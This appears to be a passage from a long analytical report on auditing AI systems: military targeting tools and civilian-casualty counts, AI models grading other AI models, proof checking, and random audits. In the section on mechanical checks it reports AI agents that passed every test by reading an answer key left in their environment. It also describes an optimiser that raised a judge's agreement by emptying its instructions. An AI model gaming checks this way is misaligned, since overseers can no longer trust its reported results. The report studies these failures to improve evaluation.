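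The center's own report describes its "AI Assistant" as a prototype that helps staff analyse information about the civilian environment during an operation. The center built it by adding its own guidance and expertise to AskSage, an AI platform the Army already uses. In one exercise, it cut the time staff needed to validate such information by 97%. The headline of Turse's article suggests that AI has taken over the assessment of civilian deaths, but the report does not describe the tool as deciding whether a strike killed civilians.

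A tool like this could prevent deaths if it alerts a planner to a school before an attack. However, the 97% measures speed, and the report gives no figure for how often the validated information was correct. The center also tested the assistant inside the Maven Smart System, the software that many US commands use to find and select targets. If a map in Maven wrongly marks a school as a warehouse, and assessors later use the same map to judge the strike, they will probably repeat the error.

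The assessments themselves may still come to use AI. A study the center commissioned on large wars recommends using AI to analyse data, and says such wars may require estimates for a whole campaign instead of a separate inquiry into each incident. That approach could be reasonable where thousands of strikes make individual inquiries impossible, provided investigators still examine some strikes in person.

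### Project Maven in Somalia

Project Maven is the Pentagon programme behind that software. It began with computer vision, AI that detects people, vehicles and buildings in drone footage and other images. The journalist Katrina Manson reports that the military introduced it in Somalia in December 2017.

Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, a joint investigation by Airwars and The Intercept, compared the two years before that date with the two years after. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) summarises the results:

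| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, at least | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes reported to have killed or injured civilians | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Most of the increase in deaths reflects the increase in strikes. At the earlier rate of 25 deaths per 64 strikes, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 people. The other 19 deaths reflect a higher toll per strike. The change in the last row is from roughly 9 of 64 strikes to 32 of 153, and a difference of that size would appear by chance about a quarter of the time.

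The comparison also cannot isolate the effect of AI. The looser rules for Somalia came in March 2017, so they covered only the last nine months of the earlier period but all of the later one. The government also let lower-ranking officers approve strikes and made more use of private contractors. Any of these changes could have led to more strikes and more civilian deaths, and so could Maven, which was meant to find more targets faster.

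Shabibi (2026), in *Maven's dawn*, concludes that there is no evidence for supporters' claims that Maven made targeting more accurate or reduced harm. Shabibi does not claim to have proved that Maven caused the deaths. Palantir, the company behind the Maven Smart System, told Airwars and The Intercept that its technology is critical to protecting civilians. A proper test would compare strikes that used Maven with similar strikes that did not, but Shabibi notes that the number of strikes that used it in Iraq and Syria is classified.

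Such a test would also have to define what counts as an error by Maven. Manson reports that the first models detected objects with less than 30% accuracy in unfamiliar terrain, and sometimes less than 10%. These figures measure how well the software recognised objects such as trucks, but not whether the people inside were correctly identified.

During a 2019 US raid in Syria on the compound of the ISIS leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander ordered an attack on it. Shabibi connects the attack to a man named Barakat, who was driving home from work with two friends. The friends died and he lost an arm. Maven correctly detected a vehicle, so a test of object detection would count this as a success, whether or not the people inside were civilians. The military rejected Barakat's claim that he was a civilian victim, and it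 has not released the results of a second review.

### Lavender

The most detailed public claims about an AI system that identifies people as fighters concern Israel's war in Gaza. In April 2024, the journalist Yuval Abraham published accounts from six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers in *+972 Magazine* and *Local Call*. They described a system called Lavender that rated how likely people in Gaza were to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or of Palestinian Islamic Jihad. They said it had marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants early in the war.

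According to these officers, the army measured the error rate by having intelligence staff check a random sample of several hundred people whom Lavender had marked. The staff judged that 90% were correctly identified, and the army then approved wide use of the system. If the same error rate applied to all 37,000 people marked, about 3,700 would have been marked by mistake.

This method is much better than waiting for someone to prove a mistake, because staff looked at cases chosen by chance. It still leaves several doubts about the 90%:

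- The checkers belonged to the organisation that ran the system. If they relied on the same phone data or informants, they would share some of its mistakes.
- They reportedly checked whether a person had links to Hamas, which also runs a civil administration. One officer said that the data used to train Lavender included civil defence workers.
- The officers said the army moved the threshold for counting someone as a militant. A figure from one sample does not apply to people added later under a lower threshold.
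- For junior militants, the army reportedly dropped its usual check after a strike on who had died, so later mistakes would not have reached the records.

The officers also said that they often spent about 20 seconds on each person before approving an attack, mainly to make sure the target was male. A woman's name would reveal an error, since the armed groups had no women. The check could not detect the error when a man had the same name as a militant or had been given a militant's old phone.

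The Israeli army denied using an AI system that identifies terrorists or predicts whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said that analysts must examine each target independently. The two sides disagree partly about what to call the system and partly about what the analysts did. A database that ranks people could fit both descriptions, but an independent examination is hard to reconcile with a review reported to take 20 seconds. The sample, the criteria and the checkers' notes would help to settle this, but none of them is public, so the 90% figure remains an anonymous account of an internal test.

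### How reliable are the outside counts?

The Pentagon's report fairly criticises outside counts. Some organisations rely heavily on media reports, which can be incomplete or wrong, and none has the military's plans, footage or intelligence. They often can't reach the site. Khan and Gopal could go door to door because ISIS had gone, but Airwars generally works remotely, using what local people, journalists and officials publish.

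Local sources can overcount or undercount civilian deaths. An armed group may describe its dead fighters as civilians to embarrass its enemy, or claim dead civilians as martyrs for its cause. Relatives may hide a man's membership because they fear punishment. Deaths in remote areas may go unreported. Common Dreams (2017) reports that the director of Airwars told Khan and Gopal that Airwars' count for Iraq might be missing a significant number of deaths.

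The totals also depend on rules about which reports to include. For Somalia, the Bureau of Investigative Journalism had estimated 10 to 58 civilian deaths from US actions since 2007. When Airwars took over the work, it estimated 71 to 139, and local sources alleged 284. Airwars had added ground operations and newly released documents, so judgement explains only part of the difference. Still, the minimum rose sevenfold, which is a reason not to treat any single outside figure as the truth.

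The Maven comparison is also inconsistent with Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* page, which gives 91 to 167 civilian deaths for the whole period since 2007, counting only incidents that US forces confirmed or whose reporting Airwars graded at least "fair". The Maven minimum of 104 deaths in four years is higher than the page's minimum for 18 years, so the comparison must rest on revised data or a looser rule for including reports. If Airwars applied the same rule before and after December 2017, the comparison between the two periods could still be sound, but the totals should not be set beside Airwars' other figures.

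These weaknesses make the outside counts uncertain, but a monitor who has never seen the target list can't copy the attacker's opinion of who was on it, as a default label does. Airwars also publishes each incident with its sources, so the military can dispute a particular death. Statisticians can compare several monitors' lists to estimate how many deaths all of them missed.

The best evidence has come from combining what each side knows. Khan and Gopal had witnesses and the coalition had strike logs, so neither could have produced the comparison alone. Such comparisons are becoming harder to make. DeCamp (2026) reports in *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year* that Africa Command stopped publishing casualty estimates and civilian-harm assessments in 2025. For a strike on 29 November 2026, the command gave the date, the target group and a location about 75 miles north-west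 of Mogadishu.

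## AI models graded by AI models

An AI judge may be less independent of the model it grades than it looks. The two may come from the same company and may have learned the same mistakes from shared training data.

### How an AI judge works

*Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) defines a judge as a function:

verdict = J(output, context)

The context is everything else the judge receives, such as the question, the scoring instructions and sometimes a correct answer. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) describes two common arrangements, in which the judge either picks the better of two answers or scores a single answer. Comparing pairs requires many more judgments as the number of models grows, since 100 models make 4,950 pairs. Scoring single answers requires fewer judgments, but the scores may shift with a different judge.

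Developers use AI judges mainly because human graders are slow and expensive. Older automatic measures compare an output's wording with a reference answer, which works poorly for open-ended questions. Privacy can also be a reason. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (Dietz, Zendel and colleagues, 2025) describes a workplace coaching service that uses a judge partly so that no human reviewer reads sensitive conversations.

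AI judges are most useful in fields where few people are qualified to grade, but their mistakes are also hardest to notice there. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) illustrates this problem. It had AI models take the Polish exam for people who want to rule on public procurement appeals, and compared an AI judge's grades with those of the examining committee. The grades differed substantially, though the study covered only one exam and 2025 models.

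According to *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026), most evaluation pipelines treat the judge model's verdicts as ground truth or adjust them using rules of thumb.

### Favouring its own outputs

Several studies have found that AI judges tend to choose their own answers over those of other models. Since a judge's own answer is sometimes the better one, this suggests bias only in cases where its answer was worse.

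Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues argue in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) that even when a judge model prefers its own inferior answer, it may not be favouring itself. A model that got a question wrong probably doesn't understand it well, so it may misjudge any answer to it. As a control, they replaced the judge's answer with an equally inferior one from another model. They count only the judge's extra preference for its own answer as favouring itself.

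| Judge | Task | Votes for its own inferior answer | Excess over other models' inferior answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | Reading comprehension | 30.0% | −6.5 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | Reading comprehension | 35.3% | +6.5 points |
| Qwen2.5 3B | Helpfulness | 41.4% | −2.3 points |
| Qwen2.5 32B | Helpfulness | 22.3% | +11.9 points |
| Gemma 2 9B | Helpfulness | 43.5% | +22.9 points |

In the first row, the judge chose its own wrong answers less often than other models' wrong answers. Roytburg and colleagues repeated four earlier studies in this way, with 16 models and nine datasets. On average, the judge's uncertainty accounted for 89.6% of the apparent self-preference, and half of the experiments no longer had a statistically significant result.

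The remaining effect may be larger in more capable judges. On the helpfulness test, the three smallest Qwen2.5 models had no excess, while the 7B, 14B and 32B versions had excesses of 4.9, 9.2 and 11.9 points. Six models from one family are weak evidence of a trend. The labels for this test also came from a majority vote of three other AI models, so an "inferior" answer is one that most of those models rated worse.

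In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), Chae, Kim and colleagues had judges grade selections instead of written text to avoid the problem of writing style. Self-preference disappeared when the judges didn't know who had made a selection. When the researchers added labels, the judges gave higher scores to selections labelled "self" and lower scores to those labelled "other", even if the labels were false. Hiding the author's identity is therefore an easy and worthwhile precaution, but it doesn't help detect mistakes that the judge and the graded model share.

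### Sharing the graded model's mistakes

Suppose a judge model marks a multiple-choice test by answering each question itself and accepting any answer that matches its own. The judge gets 80 of 100 questions right. When it and another model are both wrong, they choose the same wrong option 60% of the time.

- Model A gets 70 right, 65 of them on questions the judge also gets right. Both are wrong on 15 questions and match on nine of those, so A's score is 65 + 9 = 74.
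- Model B gets 90 right, including all 80 that the judge gets right. Both are wrong on 10 questions and match on six, so B's score is 80 + 6 = 86.
- Model C gets all 100 right. The judge marks it wrong on each of its own 20 mistakes, so C's score is 80.

The weakest model gets four points too many, and the perfect model finishes behind a model that made ten mistakes.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) reports the same pattern in real models. Each judge scored models less accurate than itself too high, especially those from the same provider, and scored more accurate models too low. The 60% figure also comes from this paper. It is the average over pairs of 71 models on HELM, a public leaderboard, where random choices among three wrong options would match a third of the time. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and more options per question,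 wrong answers matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

Choosing a judge from another company helps only a little. When two models both got a HELM question wrong, they gave the same answer about two percentage points more often if they came from the same company, after Kim and colleagues adjusted for accuracy. Accuracy had a larger effect, with more accurate models making more similar mistakes. One Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them.

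Goel, Strüber and colleagues, in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), studied judges that read written answers. They needed a measure of similarity that didn't rise just because two models were both good:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two models each get 80% of four-option questions right. If their mistakes were unrelated, they would both be right 64% of the time and share a wrong answer 1.3% of the time, so they would agree by chance 65.3% of the time. If they actually agree on 80% of questions, their similarity is (0.80 − 0.653) / (1 − 0.653), or about 0.42. The full measure also uses the probability each model gives to every option.

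Nine judges then marked 39 models' written answers to 8,707 difficult questions, without seeing the correct answers. One judge, Qwen2.5 72B, passed 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5 7B, a smaller model in the same family, and 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B. On the multiple-choice version of the test, Qwen2.5 7B had scored 41% and Llama 3.1 70B had scored 51%. After allowing for accuracy, Goel and colleagues found that all nine judges tended to give higher scores to models more similar to themselves, with correlations between 0.35 and 0.65. They acknowledge that this doesn't prove similarity caused the higher scores.

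They also compared 130 models and found that more capable ones made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. Errors in the answer key could explain part of this. When the key is wrong, models that give the right answer are all marked as making the same mistake, and more capable models would give the right answer more often.

A panel of judges has the same weakness. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. Methods that infer each judge's accuracy from how often the judges agree also have to account for these shared errors.

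Giving the judge a correct answer written by a person removes much of the problem, because the judge only has to compare two texts. This also takes far less human work than grading every output. For 50 models and 1,000 questions, people would write 1,000 answers instead of grading 50,000 outputs. The judge can still misread an answer, or reject a good one that differs from the reference.

But many tasks have no single correct answer. *Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents* (Luo and Gao, 2026) describes how Meta evaluates AI agents that talk to businesses' customers. An agent's promise to deliver in three days may be true for one shop and false for another, so the judge needs facts about the shop to grade the reply.

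### Training a system to please the judge

Developers also use judges' verdicts to train models and choose between versions of a system, which can raise the score much more than the quality.

Dietz and colleagues demonstrated this with 60 search systems from TREC, a long-running series of public tests of search technology. Umbrela, an AI judge, had graded how relevant each document was to each query, and people had graded documents separately. Dietz and colleagues then re-sorted each system's results by Umbrela's grades and scored the systems again.

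| | Original results | Results re-sorted by the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs of systems that the judge and people ranked differently | 8% | 18% |
| Correlation between the two rankings | 0.84 | 0.63 |

Among the top 20 re-sorted systems, the correlation fell to 0.44. Twelve systems scored above 0.95 out of 1 by the judge's grades but only 0.68 to 0.72 by people's grades.

Re-sorting improved the results according to people, so using the judge inside a search system was a good idea. The mistake was to use the same judge to measure the improvement. The simulation is an extreme case because the systems used the same grades that would later score them. But one real entry that contained an AI judge also scored higher by Umbrela's grades (0.81) than by people's (0.63).

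Automatic optimisation can exploit much cruder faults. Wahi's *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a judge that rated software code from 1 to 5. A second model repeatedly rewrote the judge's instructions to bring its ratings closer to those of human experts. One rewrite replaced the whole scoring guide with a placeholder. The judge then returned text without any ratings, and the evaluation software filled in a 3 for each missing one. Human ratings happened to average close to 3, so these default ratings lowered the judge's average error from 0.96 points to 0.92, and the optimiser kept the empty instructions.

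The effect can build up when each new model trains on labels from the last one. Taori and Hashimoto, in *Data Feedback Loops* (2022), give the example of pictures of healthcare workers that don't show whether the person is a doctor or a nurse. If two-thirds are labeled "nurse", a model that always picks the likelier answer will label every new picture "nurse", and the next model will train on a set with a larger share of "nurse" labels.

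They prove a limit on this growth. If each round adds m human labels and k model labels, and training adds at most δ to whatever bias is in the data, then

total added bias ≤ δ × (m + k) / m.

The limit is 2δ with equal numbers of human and model labels, and 10δ if only one new label in ten comes from a person. Without new human labels, the formula gives no limit.

Training on AI labels can still make a model more accurate. In experiments by Goel and colleagues, the average accuracy of large models rose from 75.1% to 82.5% after they trained on labels from smaller models, which were themselves 79.2% accurate. The gains were larger when the two models made different mistakes. Goel and colleagues could measure the gains because they had correct answers that came from neither model.

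### A benchmark with mostly AI-made labels

Wahi's own benchmark shows how hard it is to get such answers. To test judges of code quality, Wahi needed reliable ratings for 54 software directories. Senior engineers rated 15 of them and settled their disagreements by consensus. Wahi then tuned a strong model until its ratings were within 0.3 points of the engineers' on average. That model supplied the "ground truth" for the other 39 directories, which make up 72% of the benchmark.

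The error of 0.3 was measured on the same 15 directories that Wahi used to tune the model, so the error on the other 39 could well be larger.

The labelling model could also err consistently in one direction. Wahi found that AI judges give too much credit for tidy names and helpful comments, and too little weight to faults that appear only when the code runs. Suppose engineers would give a neat but faulty directory a 2, while both the labelling model and the judge under test give it a 4. The benchmark then records a perfect match instead of a two-point error.

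Wahi acknowledges that this is the arrangement the paper argues against, and explains that the alternative was no benchmark at all. That is a reasonable defence when the benchmark is used to spot large changes, but a weaker one when it is used to decide whether a judge is as good as an engineer. For that, engineers would need to rate a random sample of the 39 directories without seeing the model's ratings.

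### Correcting many AI labels with a few human ones

A small set of human labels can correct a much larger set of AI labels without any tuning. Suppose a judge passes 95% of a model's 10,000 outputs. People grade 200 of the outputs, chosen at random, and pass 170 of them (85%). The judge passed 190 of the same 200 (95%), so it was 10 points too generous. Applying that difference to all the outputs gives

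95% + (85% − 95%) = 85%.

This is *prediction-powered inference*. The general formula is

estimate = judge's average on the large set + average of (human grade − judge's grade) on the checked set.

In this example, the other 9,800 verdicts don't change the estimate, which equals the human pass rate on the 200 outputs. They help when the sample is unusually easy or hard. If the judge had passed 97% of the 200 and people 87%, the sample would probably have been easier than average, and the formula would still give 85% instead of 87%.

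Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (2024), give the variance of the estimate, which determines its margin of error:

variance = Var(judge) / N + Var(human − judge) / n

Here N is the number of outputs that only the judge graded (9,800), and n is the number that people also graded (200). The first term is tiny. The second depends on how often people and the judge disagree about individual outputs, which can't be calculated from the two pass rates.

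| | Estimate and 95% margin of error |
|---|---|
| 200 human labels, no judge | 85% ± 4.9 points |
| With a judge that wrongly passes 20 of the 200 | 85% ± 4.2 points |
| With a judge that wrongly passes 30 and wrongly fails 10 | 85% ± 6.1 points |

In the second row, the 9,800 extra verdicts help about as much as 80 more human labels would. Another million verdicts would leave the margin at 4.2 points. In the third row, the judge makes the estimate worse. A refined version of the method gives an unhelpful judge less weight, and with the best weight it never does worse than the human labels alone.

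The main advantage of prediction-powered inference over the Rogan–Gladen correction is that it works whatever pattern the judge's errors follow, even one that depends on the output, because it measures the judge's bias separately for each model. It requires correct human grades for a random sample of each model's outputs.

Human graders should also grade without seeing the AI judge's verdict. Dietz and colleagues cite experiments in which people who saw an AI's answer first tended to go along with it, even when it was clearly wrong.

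*Benchmarking Debiasing Methods for LLM-based Parameter Estimates* (2025) tested prediction-powered inference and a similar method on four collections of short texts. On average, both came closer to the results from a full set of expert labels than a small number of expert labels did alone. The second method performed better overall but was less consistent.

### How many human labels a judge can save

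The judge's value depends on how closely its verdicts follow the human ones. Dorner and colleagues prove that AI verdicts, however many are available, can reduce the number of human labels needed for an unbiased estimate by at most a fraction ρ², where ρ is the correlation between the AI and human verdicts.

Suppose a model is right on 900 of 1,000 questions, and a judge grades 900 of its answers correctly. The judge's 100 mistakes could fall in different places:

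| The judge's 100 mistakes | Human labels it can save |
|---|---|
| Fails 100 right answers | 44% |
| Fails 50 right answers and passes 50 wrong ones | 20% |
| Passes all 100 wrong answers | None |

The judge agrees with the truth 90% of the time in every row. In the last row it passes every answer, so its verdicts contain no information. Even in the first row, where it catches all 100 wrong answers, half of the answers it marks as wrong are correct.

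Dorner and colleagues' main theorem covers all such cases. If the judge agrees with the truth at least half the time, but no more often than the graded model is right, then ρ² is at most one half, and no unbiased method can save more than half the human labels. For yes-or-no questions, the judge's agreement with the truth equals its own accuracy in answering them, so the condition means that the judge is no more accurate than the model it grades. This is common when an older model grades a new and better one.

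The theorem assumes that each output either passes or fails, that the human labels are correct, and that people label a random sample. It also treats the judge as a black box and doesn't model which kinds of question it gets wrong. The judge's grades are more useful when they are probabilities instead of verdicts, but a similar limit applies to prediction-powered inference.

The limit on savings is higher when the judge is more accurate than the model. If the judge makes half as many mistakes, the maximum saving rises from half to three-quarters. In the example with 10,000 outputs, the judge may agree with people on as many as 90% of outputs, above the model's score of 85%. The theorem would then not apply, but the judge would still save only about 30% of the human labels.

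The savings were usually small in practice too. On a general knowledge test, judges that gave plain verdicts saved less than half the labels for every model except the much weaker Llama 2 7B, and often far less. GPT-4 also saved less than half when it judged which of two chatbot answers was better. Halving the number of expert labels is worthwhile, but a developer that would otherwise need 1,000 will still need at least several hundred.

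Skipping the correction is risky even with a judge that seems accurate. If a judge agrees with the truth 90% of the time, its score for a model can be up to 10 points too high or too low. It could therefore rank two models in the wrong order even when their true scores are almost 20 points apart, and leading models often differ by only a few points.

### Tasks with a mechanical check

The limit of one half doesn't apply to tasks where checking is much easier than doing the work. In the clearest example, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, worked with the company's model Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. He released the proof on 20 November 2026 as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The Lean community certified it as correct the next day (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, Lean community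 blog, 2026), although nobody yet understood the proof as a whole.

A proof checker applies fixed rules of logic, so a familiar style doesn't affect its verdict, and it doesn't share the prover's learned errors. It could contain a programming error, so the community used several independent checkers written in different programming languages. Two of these come with formal proofs that they can't accept a false proof, provided standard set theory is sound.

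Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, ran many of the checks using Claude Code, another Anthropic product, and published the results in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Using an Anthropic product would be a serious conflict of interest if an AI were judging the proof, but it matters little here because anyone can run the same checks without Claude, and dozens of people compiled the proof themselves and got the same file.

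A proof checker cannot determine whether the formal statement means what mathematicians intended. A computer will verify a claim about every whole number that is greater than 5 and less than 3, because no such numbers exist. People therefore had to confirm that the theorem in Alpöge's files was the Riemann hypothesis.

They could do so because Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, already contained a definition that experts had examined. Cornelißen points out in *Lean-Community bestätigt den Riemann-Beweis* (2026) that Alpöge therefore could not have tailored the statement to the proof. Two separate programs confirmed that the theorem he had proved matched the one in Mathlib. The community also checked an exported copy of the proof, so that any malicious code in the original files could not interfere.

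Even a mechanical check, such as an ordinary software test, is reliable only if the system being tested can't reach the answers or alter the test. Wahi describes AI agents that passed 100% of their tests by reading an answer key left in their working environment, when their true success rate was 68%.

Most work can't be checked as completely as a proof. A program may pass every test its developer wrote and still fail in a situation nobody thought to test, and there is no formal rule for deciding whether a legal argument is persuasive or a research idea was worth pursuing.

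### Developers that rate their own systems

Developers often use their own AI judges to grade AI models. Luo and Gao describe how Meta checks such ratings by regularly comparing both its AI judges and its human raters with a set of labels that other people have audited. They warn against using agreement between raters as a substitute. If 5% of conversations contain a fault, two raters who approve everything agree 100% of the time but find none of the faults. If they look more carefully, they will find more faults but probably disagree more often.

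Luo and Gao instead measure the share of real faults that a judge catches minus the share of good conversations that it wrongly flags. If both shares stay constant,

measured change = (share caught − share wrongly flagged) × true change.

If a judge catches 80% of faults and wrongly flags 20% of good conversations, a real 10-point improvement appears as only 6 points. The audited labels are also imperfect. Luo and Gao acknowledge that the human reference needed revision, and Meta ran the whole process on its own products.

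In September 2026, Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from under 1% in February. Leading such work is hard to define. Anthropic's own models did the rating, so a tendency to give Claude too much credit would raise the figure.

The February figure of 1% is some reassurance, because it would have been higher if the raters had often credited Claude with work that people led. A constant bias therefore can't explain most of the rise. But the bias might have grown. For example, if Claude wrote more of the records in August than in February, a rater that relied on those records could mistake writing up the work for leading it. People could test this by rating a random sample of the August work without seeing the models' ratings. Outside evaluators who already work inside AI companies would be well placed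 to do this.

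## Random audits and test cases with known answers

The benefits agency could find out how often its software is wrong by having the outside checker investigate a few hundred claimants picked by lottery. A lottery ignores both what the software said and who is guilty, so the people it picks differ from the rest only by luck. If S = 1 marks a person picked for checking, then

P(Y = 1 | D, S = 1) = P(Y = 1 | D).

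The flagged people who get checked must be guilty about as often as flagged people in general, and the same must hold for people the software did not flag. The 20 cases the agency settled fall far short of this condition because they involve people who proved their innocence.

The lottery has to include claimants the software did not flag. Suppose the checker investigates 200 of the 1,000 flagged claimants and 900 of the other 9,000, and finds 120 guilty people in the first group and 20 in the second. Each flagged person checked stands for five people, and each of the others stands for ten. The checker therefore estimates that the software caught 5 × 120 = 600 guilty people and missed 10 × 20 = 200, so its sensitivity is 75%. The checker could have estimated the precision, 60%, from the flagged group alone, but not the number of guilty people the software missed.

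Random selection determines only which cases get checked. If the checker, like the agency, counted people who didn't respond as guilty, even a perfectly random sample would contain the same default labels as the agency's file.

### When doctors check mostly the positives

Diagnostic researchers call it *verification bias* when a test's result influences who gets the reference test. *Partial verification bias correction using scaled inverse probability resampling* explains that the reference test is often expensive, slow or invasive, so doctors mostly give it to patients who have already tested positive.

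In *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, Cronin and Vickers (2008) give an example with 500 people who have a scan for cancer. The label comes from a biopsy.

| | People scanned | Had a biopsy | Biopsy found cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal scan | 100 | 75 | 50 |
| Normal scan | 400 | 40 | 5 |

A researcher who used only the 115 people who had a biopsy would count 55 cancers, 50 of them with an abnormal scan, and report a sensitivity of 91%. Specificity, the share of healthy people whom the scan clears, would be 35 out of 60, or 58%. Both figures are badly off because three-quarters of the people with abnormal scans had a biopsy, but only a tenth of those with normal scans did.

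Colin Begg and Robert Greenes published the usual correction in 1983. It assumes that, within each row of the table, people without a biopsy have cancer as often as those with one.

1. Two-thirds of the biopsies after an abnormal scan found cancer, so about 67 of the 100 people in that row have it.
2. One in eight of the biopsies after a normal scan found cancer, so 50 of the 400 people in that row have it.
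3. Sensitivity is therefore 67 / 117, or 57%. By the same method, specificity is 350 / 383, or 91%.

The scan had seemed to miss about one cancer in eleven, but it misses more than four in ten.

This mistake used to be common in published research. According to *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy*, one review of 145 studies from 1976 to 1980 found that 26% had verification bias their authors hadn't noticed, and another found it in 54% of 112 studies from major medical journals.

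The correction assumes that the scan result alone decides who gets a biopsy. That is doubtful here, because a doctor who orders a biopsy after a normal scan may have felt a lump, in which case the 40 people checked are more likely to have cancer than the other 360. If none of those 360 had cancer, the sensitivity would be 93%, close to the uncorrected figure. Choosing the 40 at random would have made the assumption true.

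Giving everyone the reference test would also solve the problem, but *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* warns that this may be clinically or ethically inappropriate. It describes a study of scans for blood clots in the lungs. Of 131 patients with normal or nearly normal scans, only 57 had angiography, the reference test. The researchers judged the other 74 by whether signs of a clot appeared later. This is easier on patients, but using a weaker check for those who test negative can make a test seem more accurate than it is, because some missed cases will never be found.

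### Weighting each case by its chance of being checked

The Begg–Greenes calculation is an example of a more general rule, which Daniel Horvitz and Donovan Thompson published in 1952. Give every checked case a weight of one divided by its chance of being checked, then add up the weights:

estimated total = Σ yᵢ / πᵢ

The sum runs over the checked cases. yᵢ is 1 if case i is of the kind being counted, such as a cancer or an error, and 0 otherwise. πᵢ is the case's chance of being checked. A person with an abnormal scan had a 75% chance of a biopsy, so each of the 50 cancers in that row counts as 1.33. A person with a normal scan had a 10% chance, so each of the five cancers there counts as 10. The totals are 67 and 50, as before.

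The rule works because a case with a one-in-ten chance of being checked turns up in about one audit out of ten and counts as ten cases when it does, so over many audits it counts once on average. The repair of the patrol model uses the same idea when it discards incidents in proportion to how often the police visited.

Every case needs some chance of being checked. If doctors never ordered a biopsy after a normal scan, no weighting could recover the cancers the scan missed. The method also needs accurate values for those chances. The main reason to prefer a planned audit is that the auditor sets them beforehand, whereas in the cancer example they have to be estimated from which patients happened to have a biopsy.

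Large weights make the result fragile. With the same 40 biopsies after a normal scan, the estimate depends heavily on how many of them find cancer:

| Cancers found among the 40 | Corrected sensitivity |
|---|---|
| 5 | 57% |
| 3 | 69% |
| 2 | 77% |
| 1 | 87% |
| 0 | 100% |

A single patient out of 500 can change the estimate by 13 percentage points. Cronin and Vickers found the same weakness in published studies. A study of self-collected swabs for cervical cancer reported a corrected sensitivity of 100%, based on 435 women, of whom 122 had the reference examination. One missed case would have lowered the sensitivity to 70%. A study of heart scans had 32 missed cases, and its estimated sensitivity of 65% was fairly stable. Changing the number of missed cases to 25 or 40 would have moved it by only three points.

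When only some patients have the reference test, a study's total size is a poor guide to its precision. In simulations of screening studies with 5,000 patients, 10% of whom had the reference test, the corrected results were about as precise as those from a study of 100 patients who all had it.

### How many cases an audit needs

Suppose a random audit checks n outputs and finds no errors. If the true error rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for p gives roughly 3/n, which is the upper limit on the true error rate at 95% confidence. This approximation is known as the *rule of three*.

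| Random cases checked, with no errors found | Highest error rate the result allows |
|---|---|
| 30 | 10% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 |

A random audit needs almost the same number of checks whether the system has produced a million outputs or a billion, so a few hundred are enough to detect an error rate as high as that of the benefits agency's system.

Auditing for rare errors takes much more work. If a check takes ten minutes, 30,000 checks take 5,000 hours, or almost three years of full-time work for one person. A system that errs once in 10,000 cases would probably fail this audit, because 30,000 of its outputs contain three errors on average. To estimate its error rate to within 20%, the auditor would need to find nearly 100 errors, which means checking about 960,000 outputs and would take one person about 90 years.

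The reviewers' own mistakes also start to matter when errors are this rare. A reviewer who wrongly marks one in 1,000 correct outputs as an error would produce 30 false positives in 30,000 checks, ten times the number of real errors. Someone else would have to re-examine every output the reviewer marked.

*Stratified sampling* reduces the number of checks needed to find rare errors. The auditor sorts the outputs into groups and checks a larger share of those in groups where errors seem more likely. Suppose a million outputs contain 100 errors, 90 of them among 10,000 outputs that users complained about. A simple random sample of 4,000 would probably contain no errors. If the auditor instead checks 2,000 of the outputs with complaints and 2,000 of the rest, the first group will yield about 18 errors. The auditor checked one in five outputs in that group, so each error counts as five, and the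 estimate for the group is about 90.

The second group will almost certainly yield no errors, but by the rule of three, 2,000 clean checks still allow up to 1,485 errors among the other 990,000 outputs. Bringing that limit down to about 100 would take 30,000 checks, the same number as before. Stratified sampling is therefore a good way to count errors where the auditor already suspects them, but showing that they are absent elsewhere still takes many checks.

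### Random audits of US tax returns

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) audits about half a percent of individual tax returns. It chooses nearly all of the returns it audits by rules, risk scores or an examiner's judgement, so these *operational audits* have selective labels. They show how much tax the chosen people underreported, which may be very different from how much everyone else underreported.

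The IRS also runs a National Research Program, which audits a stratified random sample of returns almost line by line. Between 2010 and 2014 it covered roughly 13,500 to 15,500 returns a year. *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, 2024) used both kinds of audit to study whether the IRS treats Black taxpayers differently.

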